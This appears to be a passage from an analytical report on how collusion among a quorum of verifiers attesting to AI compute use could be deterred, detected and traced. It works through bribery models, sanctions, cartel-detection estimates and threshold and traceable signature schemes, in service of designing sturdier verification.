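Raising K without adding members works much better. Under a 4-of-5 rule for the same five providers, the coalition must recruit the provider with $67.5 billion to lose. The break-even prize doubles to $47.6 billion even if the coalition's chance of exposure stays at 15%. The drawback is reduced liveness, since two members can then block a decision.

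### Side payments

Equal shares are wasteful for the coalition. With a 15% chance of exposure, the three cheapest members need about $4.8 billion, $6.0 billion and $7.9 billion respectively to break even. An equal split has to give each of them $7.9 billion, which overpays two. If they can make side payments, the total prize has to cover only what each one needs, and the condition becomes

ω × (1 − p_K) ≥ p_K × (sum of the members' sanctions).

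The three sanctions add up to $105.75 billion, so the break-even prize is $18.7 billion and the quorum protects about $311 billion. No single member's sanction determines whether the coalition can form any more, because the others can pay a reluctant member more to join.

*When One Leak Pays Forever* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption about side payments in a model of blockchain committees that hold a decryption key. It treats a coalition as a single player, which refrains only if its members' combined expected penalties cover the prize. It then looks for the smallest total of penalties that deters every possible coalition. For a k-of-n quorum in which every coalition would gain the same prize, giving all members the same penalty achieves this minimum.

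The five providers' sanctions total $308.25 billion, but because they follow Zipf's law, the three smallest make up only about a third of that. If the same total were spread evenly, each provider would have $61.65 billion to lose, and any three would together have $184.95 billion to lose. The break-even prize would rise from $18.7 billion to $32.6 billion.

Side payments may sometimes be impractical. Coalition members cannot ask a court to enforce an illegal bargain, so a member that receives the whole prize may refuse to share it. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (2019), which models groups that post deposits while jointly holding a key, points out that a colluder can offer a partner at most its own extra profit from colluding. It also concludes that coalitions of several small holders would not form, because each could profit by framing the others. But cloud companies and auditors often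 do business with one another, so they could hide a side payment in an ordinary contract.

The table combines the changes so far. The middle column also gives the maximum value of an asset that the quorum can protect if colluders can take all of it at once.

| Assumptions | Break-even prize | Value protected if β is 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $71.5 billion | $1.19 trillion |
| Individual liability | $25.1 billion | $419 billion |
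| Zipf sanctions, equal shares | $23.8 billion | $397 billion |
| Zipf sanctions, side payments | $18.7 billion | $311 billion |
| Zipf sanctions, side payments and individual liability | $6.6 billion | $109 billion |

### Bribes that nobody has to pay

An outsider may be able to corrupt a quorum of verifiers for almost nothing by promising bribes that never become payable. The coalitions discussed so far needed a real gain to divide among their members.

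Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described such a scheme in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015) and credited it to Andrew Miller. The scheme targets systems in which participants vote on a fact and receive a reward, P, if they vote with the majority. Participants who expect the others to vote truthfully can earn P by doing the same. An attacker then promises slightly more than P to anyone who votes for a falsehood, payable only if the falsehood loses.

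Suppose five verifiers each earn $20,000 when their decision matches the majority's and nothing when it does not. A prover wants three of them to certify a false claim. It promises $21,000 to every verifier that signs, payable only if the certificate fails. A verifier that cares only about money faces these payoffs:

| Other members who sign | This member refuses | This member signs |
|---|---|---|
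| 0 or 1 | $20,000 reward | $21,000 bribe |
| 2 | $20,000 reward | $20,000 reward |
| 3 or 4 | Nothing | $20,000 reward |

Signing is never worse than refusing and is usually better. If all five verifiers reason this way, they all sign, the certificate is issued and each receives the usual reward. The prover owes nothing. It risked at most $42,000, because the certificate fails only if two or fewer verifiers sign.

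Buterin stresses that even someone convinced the attack will fail does better by supporting it, since the attacker bears the cost of failure. The attacker must make the promise to pay credible, for example through a blockchain program that releases the money automatically, a trusted escrow service or a reputation for paying.

#### Members who would prefer an honest result

Verifiers may also care about the result, because a false certificate could damage the whole quorum's reputation. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that this concern is not enough to prevent bribery. In its example, a developer wants three neighbours to approve a building project that they all oppose. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for a yes vote, plus full compensation if that vote is decisive.

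The same offer works on five verifiers. Suppose each would lose $1 million if a false certificate went out, whether or not it had signed. The prover offers each verifier $1 for signing and another $1 million if exactly three of them sign, which would make every signature decisive.

- If fewer than two others sign, the certificate fails anyway, so a verifier may as well sign and collect $1.
- If exactly two others sign, its own signature causes the $1 million loss, but the prover compensates it and adds $1.
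- If three or four others sign, it loses $1 million whatever it does, so it again gains $1 by signing.

Each verifier does best to sign in every case, so all five sign. No single signature is then decisive, and the prover pays $5 in total for a certificate that costs the verifiers $5 million. Talking beforehand does not help unless they can make binding promises, because each would still gain by breaking an agreement to refuse.

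Dal Bó proves that this works for a committee of any size under any majority rule short of unanimity. Under a 5-of-5 rule, all five signatures would be decisive, so the prover would owe slightly more than $5 million. A key condition, according to the published version, *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007), is that the briber can reward decisive votes differently. If a quorum publishes each member's signature, the prover can tell which signatures were decisive. If the prover could pay only a fixed price per signature, it would have to spend about $3 million to be sure of three.

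#### How an outside sanction changes the result

Suppose a court or regulator can punish any verifier that signs a false claim, so that signing carries an expected loss of S. In Buterin's scheme, a verifier that expects three or four others to sign then gets $20,000 − S for signing and nothing for refusing, so it does better to refuse if S is more than $20,000. If fewer others sign, signing gains at most $1,000 before the sanction, so refusing is still better. An expected sanction larger than the honest reward therefore makes refusal the best choice whatever the others do.

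Deterring a verifier does not take a large penalty. If its chance of exposure is 5.27%, a sanction of about $380,000 produces an expected loss of $20,000. The prover can respond by offering more, but it then has to pay when the attack succeeds, so the attack is no longer free. The cheapest approach is to pay three members enough to cover their expected sanctions. If each could lose $20 million, this would cost the prover about $3.2 million.

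Dal Bó reaches the same conclusion for members who also dislike the result. Let D be what each member loses if the false certificate goes out, and S what a member expects to lose personally by signing. For five members and a threshold of three, the cheapest successful bribe is the smaller of

3 × (D + S) and 5 × S.

With D at $1 million, the price is almost nothing if S is zero. If S is $300,000, paying all five members $300,000 each is cheapest, for a total of $1.5 million. If S is $2 million, buying three members for $3 million each costs $9 million, which is less than the $10 million it would take to pay all five $2 million each.

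The sanction has to come from outside the quorum. Buterin discusses a proposal that participants put down large deposits and lose them if they are in the minority in a close vote. The attacker must then promise more than the deposit, but still pays nothing if the promise persuades enough people. In a corrupted quorum, the honest members are the minority, so such a rule would punish them. Buterin (2015), in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, makes the broader point that an attacker large enough to succeed in a blockchain vote bears no cost within the system.

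#### Punishing the whole quorum

Joint liability deters collusion effectively only if it covers the members who took part and spares those who refused. Punishing all five members for any false certificate, for example by disbanding the quorum, may encourage them to watch one another, but it does little to stop them from accepting bribes. A member that refuses a bribe suffers with the rest, so the punishment belongs in D rather than S.

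Collective punishment also weakens as the quorum grows. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, studies bribes to Bitcoin miners, who run the computers that maintain the currency's records. A successful attack might destroy the value of their future income, but a small miner barely changes the chance of success, so it will accept a bribe worth a small fraction of that loss. If a miner's chance of deciding the outcome is roughly proportional to its size, five equal miners would together accept a fifth of their total loss, and 50 equal miners a fiftieth. Each member of a five-person quorum has more influence than most miners, but enlarging the quorum to spread trust could make bribery cheaper.

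A briber can also lower the price by convincing members that it has already won, because they then see little point in holding out. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* cites the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who tried to bribe members of a jury. According to a witness, he apparently wanted each juror to believe that he had already bought the others.

All these schemes depend on members who respond only to money and consequences. Buterin acknowledges that Bitcoin and similar currencies have survived despite being theoretically vulnerable, perhaps because enough participants are unwilling to help an attacker. Some verifiers would presumably also refuse on principle, but a designer would be unwise to assume that three out of any five would.

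### Gains that outlast the punishment

A forbidden training run may produce a model that is useful for years. If colluders can get its full value at once (β close to 1), the quorum protects only the amounts in the middle column of the earlier table, such as $18.7 billion with Zipf sanctions and side payments. If they also keep the model after exposure, the $18.7 billion falls to about $15.9 billion, which is 15% of their combined sanctions.

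Lin and colleagues analyse gains that continue after a single act of collusion. In the blockchains they study, users encrypt their pending trades and a committee decrypts them once the order is fixed. If a coalition sells the decryption key early, the buyer can read and exploit every later batch encrypted with it. To deter the sale, the members' expected penalties must cover the total value of every batch the key opens, with later batches discounted.

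In one example, early access is worth $50,000 per period, and each period's value counts for 5% less than the previous one's. If the key works for only one period, an expected penalty of $50,000 is enough. If it works for four periods, the expected penalty has to be about $185,000, and if it works forever, $1 million.

A key that signs certificates for AI compute could raise the same problem. Suppose a false certificate is worth $1 million a week to a prover, and the colluders keep what they earn even if investigators later expose them. With a 15% chance of exposure, a coalition that rebuilds a key valid for a week needs combined sanctions of at least $6.7 million to deter it. For a key valid for a year, the figure is $347 million. (This ignores discounting.)

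Frequent key replacement helps only if someone notices the collusion. Lin and colleagues assume that a leak becomes public and ends the leakers' role. If nobody knows which members leaked the key, those members will also receive shares of the new key and can collude again.

A trained model is harder to deal with because it keeps working after a key expires. No fixed penalty can deter a gain that continues indefinitely and hardly loses value over time, but Lin and colleagues find that a penalty that grows with use can deter it. Here, a regulator could fine the colluders for each month the forbidden model ran, by at least as much as it earned that month. The regulator would have to find out that the model was running and who was benefiting from it, and even then the fine could not exceed what the colluders owned.

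### States as members

Under a treaty, some or all of the verifiers could be states. No court can jail a government, and a fine works only if the government agrees to pay it. The main threat against a colluding state is that the other states will stop cooperating.

Aarne and Petrie examine how strong this threat might be in an appendix to their study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, proposed devices that would enforce rules on AI chips. They model two rival blocs that have agreed to limit AI development. Either bloc can secretly break the agreement, but once the other finds out, it abandons the agreement too, and both race to build the most capable AI.

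They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at zero. Let w be the value of winning, d the chance that a race ends in a catastrophe for both, and s the chance that the bloc that cheated first wins if there is no catastrophe. Cheating is unattractive as long as

w × (1 − d) × s < 1.

In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation and a race has a 10% chance of catastrophe. The agreement is then stable if the first to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation, the limit falls to 56%, so even a modest head start makes cheating worthwhile.

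If catastrophe is likely enough, cheating is never worthwhile, however large the head start. Under the formula, this threshold is 1 − 1/w, which is 33% when w is 1.5. Aarne and Petrie give it as 1/w, or 67%, which appears to be a mistake.

#### What detection does

Detection deters a company because a penalty follows, but in the two-bloc model it matters because it shortens the cheating bloc's head start. If the other bloc finds out immediately, both have roughly equal chances in the race, but if it finds out after two years, it may be too late to catch up.

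Suppose a cheating bloc wins half the time if its rival detects the violation early, and 95% of the time if the rival detects it late. To keep the bloc's overall chance of winning below 74%, early detection has to happen at least 47% of the time. The baseline for cloud companies puts the chance of early detection at 15%, which is far too low, since the bloc would win about 88% of the time. At that rate, the agreement would be stable only if the chance of catastrophe were above about 24%.

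A quorum of verifiers is one way to detect violations early, so collusion among its members undermines deterrence. If three of five states colluded, they could falsely certify that one of them was complying and give it time to build a lead. The other two might suspect a violation but would have no certificate to support their suspicions.

The type of agreement also affects the head start a cheating bloc gets. If an agreement only verifies what the parties do, each can redirect its chips at once when the other cheats. If the devices themselves enforce the rules, a bloc that has secretly disabled this enforcement gets a longer head start, because its rival needs time to remove the restrictions from its own chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect agreements based on verification to be more stable in most cases, but add that such an agreement could collapse very quickly because both sides would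 have large amounts of unrestricted computing power.

#### Limits of retaliation

Retaliation looks credible in the model because if one bloc races, the other will lose everything by keeping its promises. In reality, states would probably prefer being dominated by a rival to a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this makes cheating more tempting. If losing the race were worth 0.3 instead of zero, the limit on the cheater's chance of winning in their main example would fall from 74% to about 68%.

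Abandoning the whole agreement is also a disproportionate response to a small violation. A state that signed one doubtful certificate might reasonably expect the others to overlook it. One milder response is a period of more intrusive inspections, which Aarne and Petrie mention as a way for an offender to rebuild trust. Another is to require chips to have a government licence and withhold it from the offender. But in one arrangement they describe, a licence from any one of several major states is enough. An offender in that group could license its own chips, so the others couldn't shut them down.

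The model has only two players, so it has little direct bearing on a quorum of five states. If three collude, the two honest states may together have too little computing power to make a race frightening. But the colluders may distrust one another, because the one that secretly trains the AI model could dominate its partners as well. The other two would have reason to demand access to the AI model in advance, which would be hard to arrange without leaving evidence.

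No form of retaliation helps if one state is confident from the start that it will gain a lasting lead. In Aarne and Petrie's main example, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would refuse to join unless the chance of catastrophe was above about 17%, or the others offered concessions that made cooperation about 8% more valuable to it. An article in War on the Rocks, a publication on military affairs, similarly predicts that an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs would work only if neither side thinks a temporary lead will become permanent. The parties would make punishment more predictable by settling in advance what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences are, but a state that expected to win outright might accept those consequences.

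### When sanctions do deter

Even with the least favourable assumptions in the earlier table, a prover would need to offer large cloud companies $6.6 billion. Few provers other than states could afford that, and many false attestations would be worth much less to a prover. Sanctions should therefore work well against routine cheating, such as hiding where a small number of chips are, provided that at most two of the five members have little to lose.

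The $135 billion figure may also be too low for the largest companies. It assumes that shares fall by 7.5%, but Shamis and colleagues mention that shares of Okta, which manages login systems, fell by about 12% after news of a breach. A 12% fall would cost a company worth $1.8 trillion about $216 billion. If every member faced a fall that large, each break-even prize in this section based on the $135 billion figure would rise by 60%.

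Fines would probably add little. European data-protection law allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, but the credit-reporting company Equifax settled claims over its data breach for $575 million, less than 0.5% of $135 billion. When investors sell the shares, they already account for fines and the other costs that Shamis and colleagues list, so adding those costs to the fall in share value would count part of the loss twice.

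#### Criminal liability

Prison punishes individuals directly, so it is a separate deterrent from a loss in the company's value. This matters when the person who signs an attestation has different interests from the employer. Suppose a manager who can sign for a large cloud provider owns $1 million of its shares. A 7.5% fall in the share price would reduce the company's value by $135 billion but cost the manager only $75,000. At a 15% chance of exposure, the manager's expected loss on the shares is about $11,000, and a briber could easily offer more.

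If the same manager would give up $10 million to avoid prison, the expected loss rises by $1.5 million, which is a much stronger deterrent than the fall in share value. However, three such managers would break even on a prize of only about $5.3 million, while their companies would need $71.5 billion. On these illustrative figures, criminal liability seems most useful when nobody can sign alone. If each company required three staff to approve an attestation, an outsider would have to corrupt nine people instead of three. The prospect of a $135 billion loss gives companies a good reason to impose such rules.

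Criminal law also has limits across borders. A verifier may work in a country that refuses to extradite its citizens, or its own government may have ordered the false statement. In the Supermicro case, one of the three men charged has not yet appeared in court.

#### Loss of future business

A small auditor may have few assets to seize, but it can still lose its income. Suppose a verifier earns $4 million a year in profit from attestations, and each year's profit counts for 5% less than the previous year's. Its future profits are worth about $80 million today. If a coalition has a 15% chance of exposure and every member would lose its business, each member would need at least $14.1 million to break even. A coalition of three would need $42.4 million in total.

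Customers or a treaty body can impose this sanction by refusing to accept the verifier's signature, without a court having to collect anything. The sanction also grows as the scheme succeeds, since a verifier with more customers has more to lose. Paying verifiers well for honest work could therefore deter collusion, as long as they would lose that income if their collusion were exposed.

The effect depends on how long a verifier expects to stay in business. If the same verifier's contract ends in a year and it doesn't expect a renewal, it has only $4 million at stake. Three verifiers in that position would break even on a prize of about $2.1 million. A coalition seeking members with the least to lose would recruit these verifiers first.

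## How collusion is detected and pinned on its members

If a quorum of three out of five verifiers signs a certificate, their signatures look the same whether they inspected the chips or only agreed to say that they had. Their agreement is therefore not evidence of honesty. Detecting collusion requires a fact from outside the quorum that contradicts the certificate, and punishing it also requires attribution, which means proving which members took part.

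A contradiction is stronger evidence of collusion when the quorum rarely makes honest errors. In the earlier 3-of-5 example, three members had agreed to sign 1% of false claims, and honest error let through 0.12%, so about nine in ten false certificates came from collusion. Investigators would still have to rule out theft, deception and shared hardware flaws.

### Evidence from outside the quorum

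Baker and colleagues describe several sources of evidence that would not depend on verifiers' signatures. Inspectors could rerun part of a declared training run on a separate, physically secured cluster and compare the results. These may not match exactly, because the same AI computation can vary slightly from run to run. A developer might also design its data to pass a partial rerun. Power meters could show roughly how much a data centre had computed, although small violations could fall within their margin of error. Other devices could intercept the traffic between chips and check it against the declared work.

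Staff may also reveal a violation by reporting it or by contradicting one another in interviews, and intelligence agencies may discover one on their own. Aarne and Petrie expect agencies to pass such findings to an international body, as they do for nuclear weapons technology.

Most of the technical checks are still proposals, and Baker and colleagues expect provers to be able to get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation, but how well they work depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. The Taiwanese server scheme was discovered more simply, when customs asked for a permit.

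### How much a random sample catches

Checking everything twice would be expensive, so inspectors would probably recheck a random sample. If each false item has a chance r of being in the sample and there are m false items, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − r)^m.

Aarne and Petrie apply this to the factories that would make flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Inspectors would take about one finished device in 1,000, feed it unexpected inputs, tamper with it to see whether it disables itself, and compare detailed images of the chip with the approved design. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be 63%. (A footnote in their report mislabels the formula as the chance that the sample contains none of them, which is actually 37%.)

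| Compromised devices | Chance of a catch, testing 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a catch, testing 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | over 99.9% |

Sampling works well against violations that need many devices. Aarne and Petrie note that evading limits on AI development would require many compromised chips, but stealing a powerful model might require only one. Testing one device in 1,000 would almost never catch such a theft.

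The 63% also assumes that every test is thorough and every tester honest. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors might image only some of the sampled chips to save money. If they imaged half, and only imaging could reveal the flaw, the chance of finding it would fall to 39%. If instead every sampled chip were tested thoroughly, but the chips went at random to five facilities of equal size and two of the five were corrupt, the chance would be 45%. It would be zero if the coalition controlled all five.

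The same formula can be applied to certificates, though this is an inference. If outside inspectors recheck 10% of weekly certificates at random, they have a 79% chance of catching at least one of the roughly 15 false ones that a 100-day training run would need. Rechecking 10% of registry entries catches a false entry only 10% of the time, because members have to tell that lie only once.

### The weakest check

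Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks: that declared computations took place as described, that they followed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. A prover needs to defeat only one of these checks and will choose the one least likely to catch it, so the whole regime is about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest check.

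If the four checks had an 80%, 60%, 50% and 10% chance of catching a violation, a careful prover would face only a 10% risk of being caught. Raising the 80% to 95% would not change that risk. Adding a second, independent check to the weakest task, such as a whistleblower programme with a 15% chance of success, would raise it to 23.5%. Since staff can report any kind of violation, the programme would also strengthen the other three tasks.

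This is only an approximation. Baker and colleagues point out that a prover could combine small violations across several tasks and might accept a higher risk if the safest method cost much more.

The weakest check also determines whether a prover needs to corrupt verifiers. If it can hide chips with a 10% risk of discovery, it has little reason to attempt a bribe with a 15% risk. Making collusion riskier would then protect the quorum's reputation without making the agreement much harder to break.

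### Members who confess

A member of the coalition can provide evidence that no inspection would find, such as messages between the colluders. Competition authorities encourage this with leniency programmes, which reduce or cancel the penalty for a company that reports its own cartel.

*Probability of Cartel Detection* (Galano and García Oré, 2026) describes how Peru's leniency programme depended on criminal law. A 1996 law let companies avoid fines by giving information, but none applied under it, possibly because prosecutors could still bring criminal charges. Peru repealed the criminal provision in 2008. The authority received its first application in 2012 and had received 27 by 2022, although the yearly number stagnated from 2019. Criminal prosecution returned in 2020 without immunity for those who confessed, and a 2023 law added immunity for companies that had received full leniency.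 Other factors may also have affected the number of applications.

The threat of prison gives managers who sign attestations a reason not to collude, but it also gives guilty managers a reason not to confess. To deter collusion and still encourage confessions, a regime would have to offer immunity to members who come forward.

Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, point out that a company in an active cartel gives up future profits by confessing, while a company whose cartel has already collapsed does not. Once verifiers have been paid for a single false certificate, they have no future profits from it to protect, so they might be more tempted by leniency than members of an active cartel are. A prover could reduce this temptation by paying in instalments.

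The more people who know about a scheme, the more likely it is that someone reports it. If each person independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure is 5.9% with three people and 16.6% with nine. Requiring three staff at each company to approve an attestation would make a leak more likely and bribery more expensive.

### Whether members are exposed independently

The leak probabilities above are based on the assumption that people decide independently whether to report. Shamis and colleagues make the same assumption about the exposure of quorum members.

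The assumption that colluders are caught independently of one another is doubtful for quorums that report facts. All the colluders sign the same false certificate, so an inspector who finds that the chips are missing has evidence against all of them. Each member also runs its own risk of exposure, for example through a payment hidden in its accounts or an employee who finds out.

The table keeps each member's chance of exposure at the baseline of 5.27% and varies how much of that chance comes from a trace that all three share. Each member again faces a sanction of $135 billion under joint liability.

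| How exposure arises | Chance that investigators expose the coalition | Break-even prize |
|---|---|---|
| Separate traces only | 15.0% | $71.5 billion |
| A 3% chance from a shared trace, the rest separate | 9.7% | $43.3 billion |
| One shared trace only | 5.3% | $22.5 billion |

A designer who estimates one member's risk and assumes the members' risks are independent will overstate deterrence if the members share a trace. In the last row, the real break-even prize is less than a third of what the designer would calculate.

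Assuming that members are exposed independently can also understate the risk to each one. Shamis and colleagues derive a 5.27% risk for each member from an estimate of 15% for the whole coalition. If a single trace exposes everyone, each member's risk is also 15%, and the break-even prize under individual liability would be $71.5 billion rather than $25.1 billion. However, a shared trace means that raising K from three to five makes exposure no more likely, so assuming independence overstates the benefit of a higher threshold.

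Colluders can create this dependence themselves by using one intermediary for all their messages and payments. This leaves fewer separate traces to hide, but one mistake by the intermediary can expose all of them.

### The figure borrowed from cartels

The baseline's 15% is based on *Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991), which estimated that US federal authorities had at most a 13% to 17% chance of detecting a given cartel each year.

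#### How the estimate works

Nobody can count the cartels that escape detection, so Bryant and Eckard used the lifetimes of cartels that the Justice Department had prosecuted. According to Harrington and Wei, the data covered 184 convictions between 1961 and 1988. Their model assumes that new cartels form at a constant average rate and that an existing cartel has the same chance of ending each year, whatever its age.

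Galano and García Oré explain that once a population of cartels is stable, its death rate is one divided by the average lifetime. If prosecuted cartels lasted six years on average, for example, the death rate would be one-sixth per year, which gives about a 15% chance that a cartel ends in a given year. The estimate would be higher if the records contained more short-lived cartels.

These records include only cartels that the authorities caught. Bryant and Eckard suggested that undetected cartels probably last at least as long, which would make their estimate an upper bound. Other researchers have argued that very short cartels tend to go unnoticed, which would bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Harrington and Wei show that neither bias occurs if all cartels face the same risks, because the cartels that authorities discover are then representative of the rest.

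Harrington and Wei identify a more serious problem. A cartel can also end because its members fall out or market conditions change, so the 15% is the chance that it either collapses or gets caught. If the chance of collapse is 10% a year, the chance of discovery, d, follows from

(1 − 0.10) × (1 − d) = 0.85,

which makes d about 5.6%. It would be the full 15% only if cartels never collapsed without help from the authorities. Harrington and Wei list several studies that misread the figure, including an earlier one by Harrington. Allowing for differences between cartels, they put the combined chance of collapse or discovery at 17%.

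If 5.6% were the right figure for a coalition of three verifiers, the baseline break-even prize would fall from $71.5 billion to $23.8 billion.

#### Later estimates

The table combines estimates reviewed by Galano and García Oré, their own for Peru, and one for developing countries that Harrington and Wei report.

| Cartels studied | Estimated chance per year |
|---|---|
| United States, 1961–88 | 13–17% |
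| United States, later model based on enforcement outcomes | 11–23% |
| European Union, from cartel lifetimes | about 13% |
| European Union, from repeat offenders | 10–20% |
| Spain | 10.7% |
| More than 20 developing countries, 1995–2013 | 24% |
| Peru, from cases since 1992 | 18–31% |

The estimate from repeat offenders comes from *A tip of the iceberg?* (Ormosi, 2011), which uses a method from ecologists' studies of wild animals. Researchers catch, mark and release animals, then record which ones they catch again. An animal caught in the first and third years but not the second must have been alive in the second, so the researchers know they missed it that year. Ormosi applied the same reasoning to companies that the European Commission had caught in more than one cartel. The data cover 588 companies discovered between 1985 and 2009.

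Unlike Bryant and Eckard's method, this one allows the chance of detection to change over time. Ormosi also criticises the earlier studies for assuming that cartels are independent of one another, which they probably are not. But the capture method also uses data only from companies caught at least once. Companies that are never caught are presumably no easier to catch, so Ormosi treats the estimate of that chance, less than one-fifth, as another upper bound.

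Regulators can be too optimistic about these rates. In 2013, Peru's competition authority recommended that officials calculating fines assume a 41% to 60% chance of detection, and since 2021 the range has been 26% to 54%. Galano and García Oré found no explanation of how the authority had arrived at either range. The midpoint of their own estimate is 25%. If a cartel gains $10 million and the authority assumes a 50% chance of detection, it will set the fine at $20 million so that the expected loss equals the gain. If the real chance is 25%, the fine would have to be $40 million.

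#### From a year to a month

Shamis and colleagues define the 15% as the chance of exposure while colluders are exploiting a secret, but Bryant and Eckard's figure is for a whole year. The extractable fraction of 6% corresponds to roughly one month of stock-market trading. A 15% yearly chance is about 1.35% a month. With that monthly figure, the baseline's break-even prize would be about $5.5 billion instead of $71.5 billion, and the total value the quorum could protect would fall from $1.19 trillion to about $92 billion.

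This correction may go too far, because investigators can expose a scheme after it has ended. Suppose that colluders keep the prize if they stay hidden for the first month, but face a 15% chance of punishment over the first year. The break-even prize is then about $61.6 billion, much closer to the baseline. The result depends mainly on whether the evidence lasts.

#### How far cartels resemble verifiers

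*Detecting Cartels* describes how economists can look for the effects of collusion in data on prices, quantities and market shares. This screening only identifies suspicious markets, and authorities still have to verify the suspicion and prosecute. The paper also describes how a sales representative may grow suspicious after being told not to bid for certain customers. A false compute certificate leaves no comparable pattern in prices. The prover who pays for it has no reason to complain, and the states or customers it deceives may never see its effects.

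Hardware can leave physical evidence. Shamis and colleagues suggest that signs of tampering and faulty attestations might make collusion among verifiers more likely to be detected than cartels. This seems plausible for a false registry entry, which an inspector can check months later, but much less plausible for key shares that members combine in private.

The cartel estimates also come from authorities with experienced investigators and legal powers, which a new treaty body may lack. For AI compute, 15% is better treated as an optimistic assumption than a measurement, especially for a brief act of collusion. A regime that rechecks a known share of certificates could calculate its own figure, at least for claims inspectors can still test.

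### Identifying the signers

An inspector who discovers a false certificate still has to establish who was responsible. This is easiest when each member signs with its own key and the certificate carries K separate signatures. Boneh and Komlo (2022), in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, give the example of a bank transfer that three of five executives must approve. If the transfer is fraudulent, the signatures identify the three who approved it. Bitcoin accounts that require several signatures work this way. The disadvantages are that the record gets longer as K rises and that everyone can see who signed.

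An ordinary threshold signature combines the members' contributions into one short signature that doesn't show which members signed. *FedPoP* (İşler, van Kempen and colleagues, 2025) uses such signatures to let people prove that they helped to train an AI model without revealing their identities. In a quorum of verifiers, the same property would protect colluders. Any of ten groups of three could have produced a false 3-of-5 certificate, and each member belongs to six of those groups, so the signature alone gives no reason to suspect one member more than another.

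Boneh and Komlo propose a compromise in which the public cannot see who signed but a designated tracer can. In outline, it works as follows:

1. At least K members produce a signature that identifies them.
2. They encrypt it, so that only the tracer's secret key can open it.
3. They attach a mathematical proof that the encrypted signature is valid. The proof reveals neither the signers nor the value of K.
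4. If the statement turns out to be false, the tracer decrypts the signature and learns whose keys produced it.

A coalition cannot make the trace point to innocent members, but tracing identifies keys rather than people, so a member whose key was stolen will look guilty. Tracing also depends on the tracer, who could lose the tracing key or refuse to use it. Boneh and Komlo suggest that several parties could hold the tracing key in shares, but enough of them could then collude to block an investigation or reveal the signers of honest statements. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2024) criticises the scheme for assuming that both the tracer and the party that combines the signatures are honest, and proposes a decentralised alternative.

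#### When members pool a shared key

Threshold signatures can identify members only if the members use the signing procedure. K members can bypass it by combining their shares to rebuild the key. In the earlier 2-of-3 example, where the members held 11, 15 and 19, any two of them would rebuild the same key, 7, so the key doesn't show which two rebuilt it.

Giving each member its own signing key avoids this problem, because there is no common key to rebuild. Even if members share their keys, any signature they produce can be traced to one of those keys. Separate keys do not work for a secret that must be a single key, such as one that decrypts confidential data. If the chance of proving who rebuilt that key is close to zero, a $135 billion sanction adds very little deterrence.

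#### Tracing shares that members sell

*Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) considers a buyer who advertises for shares of a secret, offering large payments and promising to use cryptography to protect sellers from being caught. Traceable secret sharing is designed to let the secret's owner prove whose shares leaked despite these protections.

*Traceable Secret Sharing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024) studies sellers who are too few to rebuild the secret themselves. According to Hoffmann's *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem*, the sellers in this model build a program that contains their shares and returns the secret to a buyer who supplies enough further shares.

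The 2-of-3 example shows how an investigator might trace such a program. Suppose it contains one share and asks for another. Given the second member's real share, 15, it outputs 7 whichever share is inside. If the investigator enters 16 instead, the program draws a different line and gives a different answer. That answer is 6 if it contains the first member's share and 10 if it contains the third's. (A real program might try to recognise such tests, so practical schemes have to be more elaborate.)

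Two papers from 2025 extend the idea. In *Traceable Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications*, Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues note that earlier schemes assumed valid shares and honest shareholders, and they add protection against members or a dealer who cheat. In *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*, Goyal, Jain and Partap consider more general rules about which groups can rebuild the secret, and again focus on groups that cannot do so alone.

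This makes it riskier for one or two members of a 3-of-5 quorum to look for an outside buyer. It does not solve full coalitions, because three members can rebuild the key, destroy any record of how they did it, and sell only the key. No test of that key can show which three members rebuilt it.

#### Members who contradict themselves

Another approach looks for members who have signed incompatible statements. Many blockchains and databases use a consensus protocol, a procedure that keeps several computers in agreement even if some fail or cheat. If too many cheat, different computers may accept conflicting decisions. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (2020) examines how honest participants can then produce cryptographic proof of who was responsible.

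Collusion can be pinned on specific members because two groups that each contain more than half of the members must overlap. If two contradictory statements each carry K signatures from the same n members, at least 2K − n members must have signed both. That is at least one member in a 3-of-5 quorum and at least three in a 4-of-5 quorum. A higher K therefore improves attribution, if the signatures identify the signers, and also makes collusion harder.

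Real protocols are more complicated because members vote in several rounds. *BFT Protocol Forensics* finds that if a protocol lets investigators identify any culprits, they can usually identify at least t + 1, where t is the number of cheating members the protocol can tolerate. The exception is HotStuff-null, which lets them identify only one.

For AI chips, this would help against the state in the earlier example that signs stricter rules but secretly extends the old ones. Investigators would need to obtain the extension.

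*CFT-Forensics* (2023) defines a protocol as accountable if, whenever its consistency has failed, an audit of the participants' records can identify at least one culprit, with proof. Such an audit would not help against an ordinary false certificate, because it identifies nobody when consistency has not failed. Three verifiers who falsely certify what a warehouse contains may follow every step of the protocol and never contradict themselves, and the audit does not examine the warehouse.

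#### From a key to a guilty member

Even separate signatures on a false claim prove only that someone used the members' keys. They don't prove that the members knew the claim was false or had an agreement with one another.

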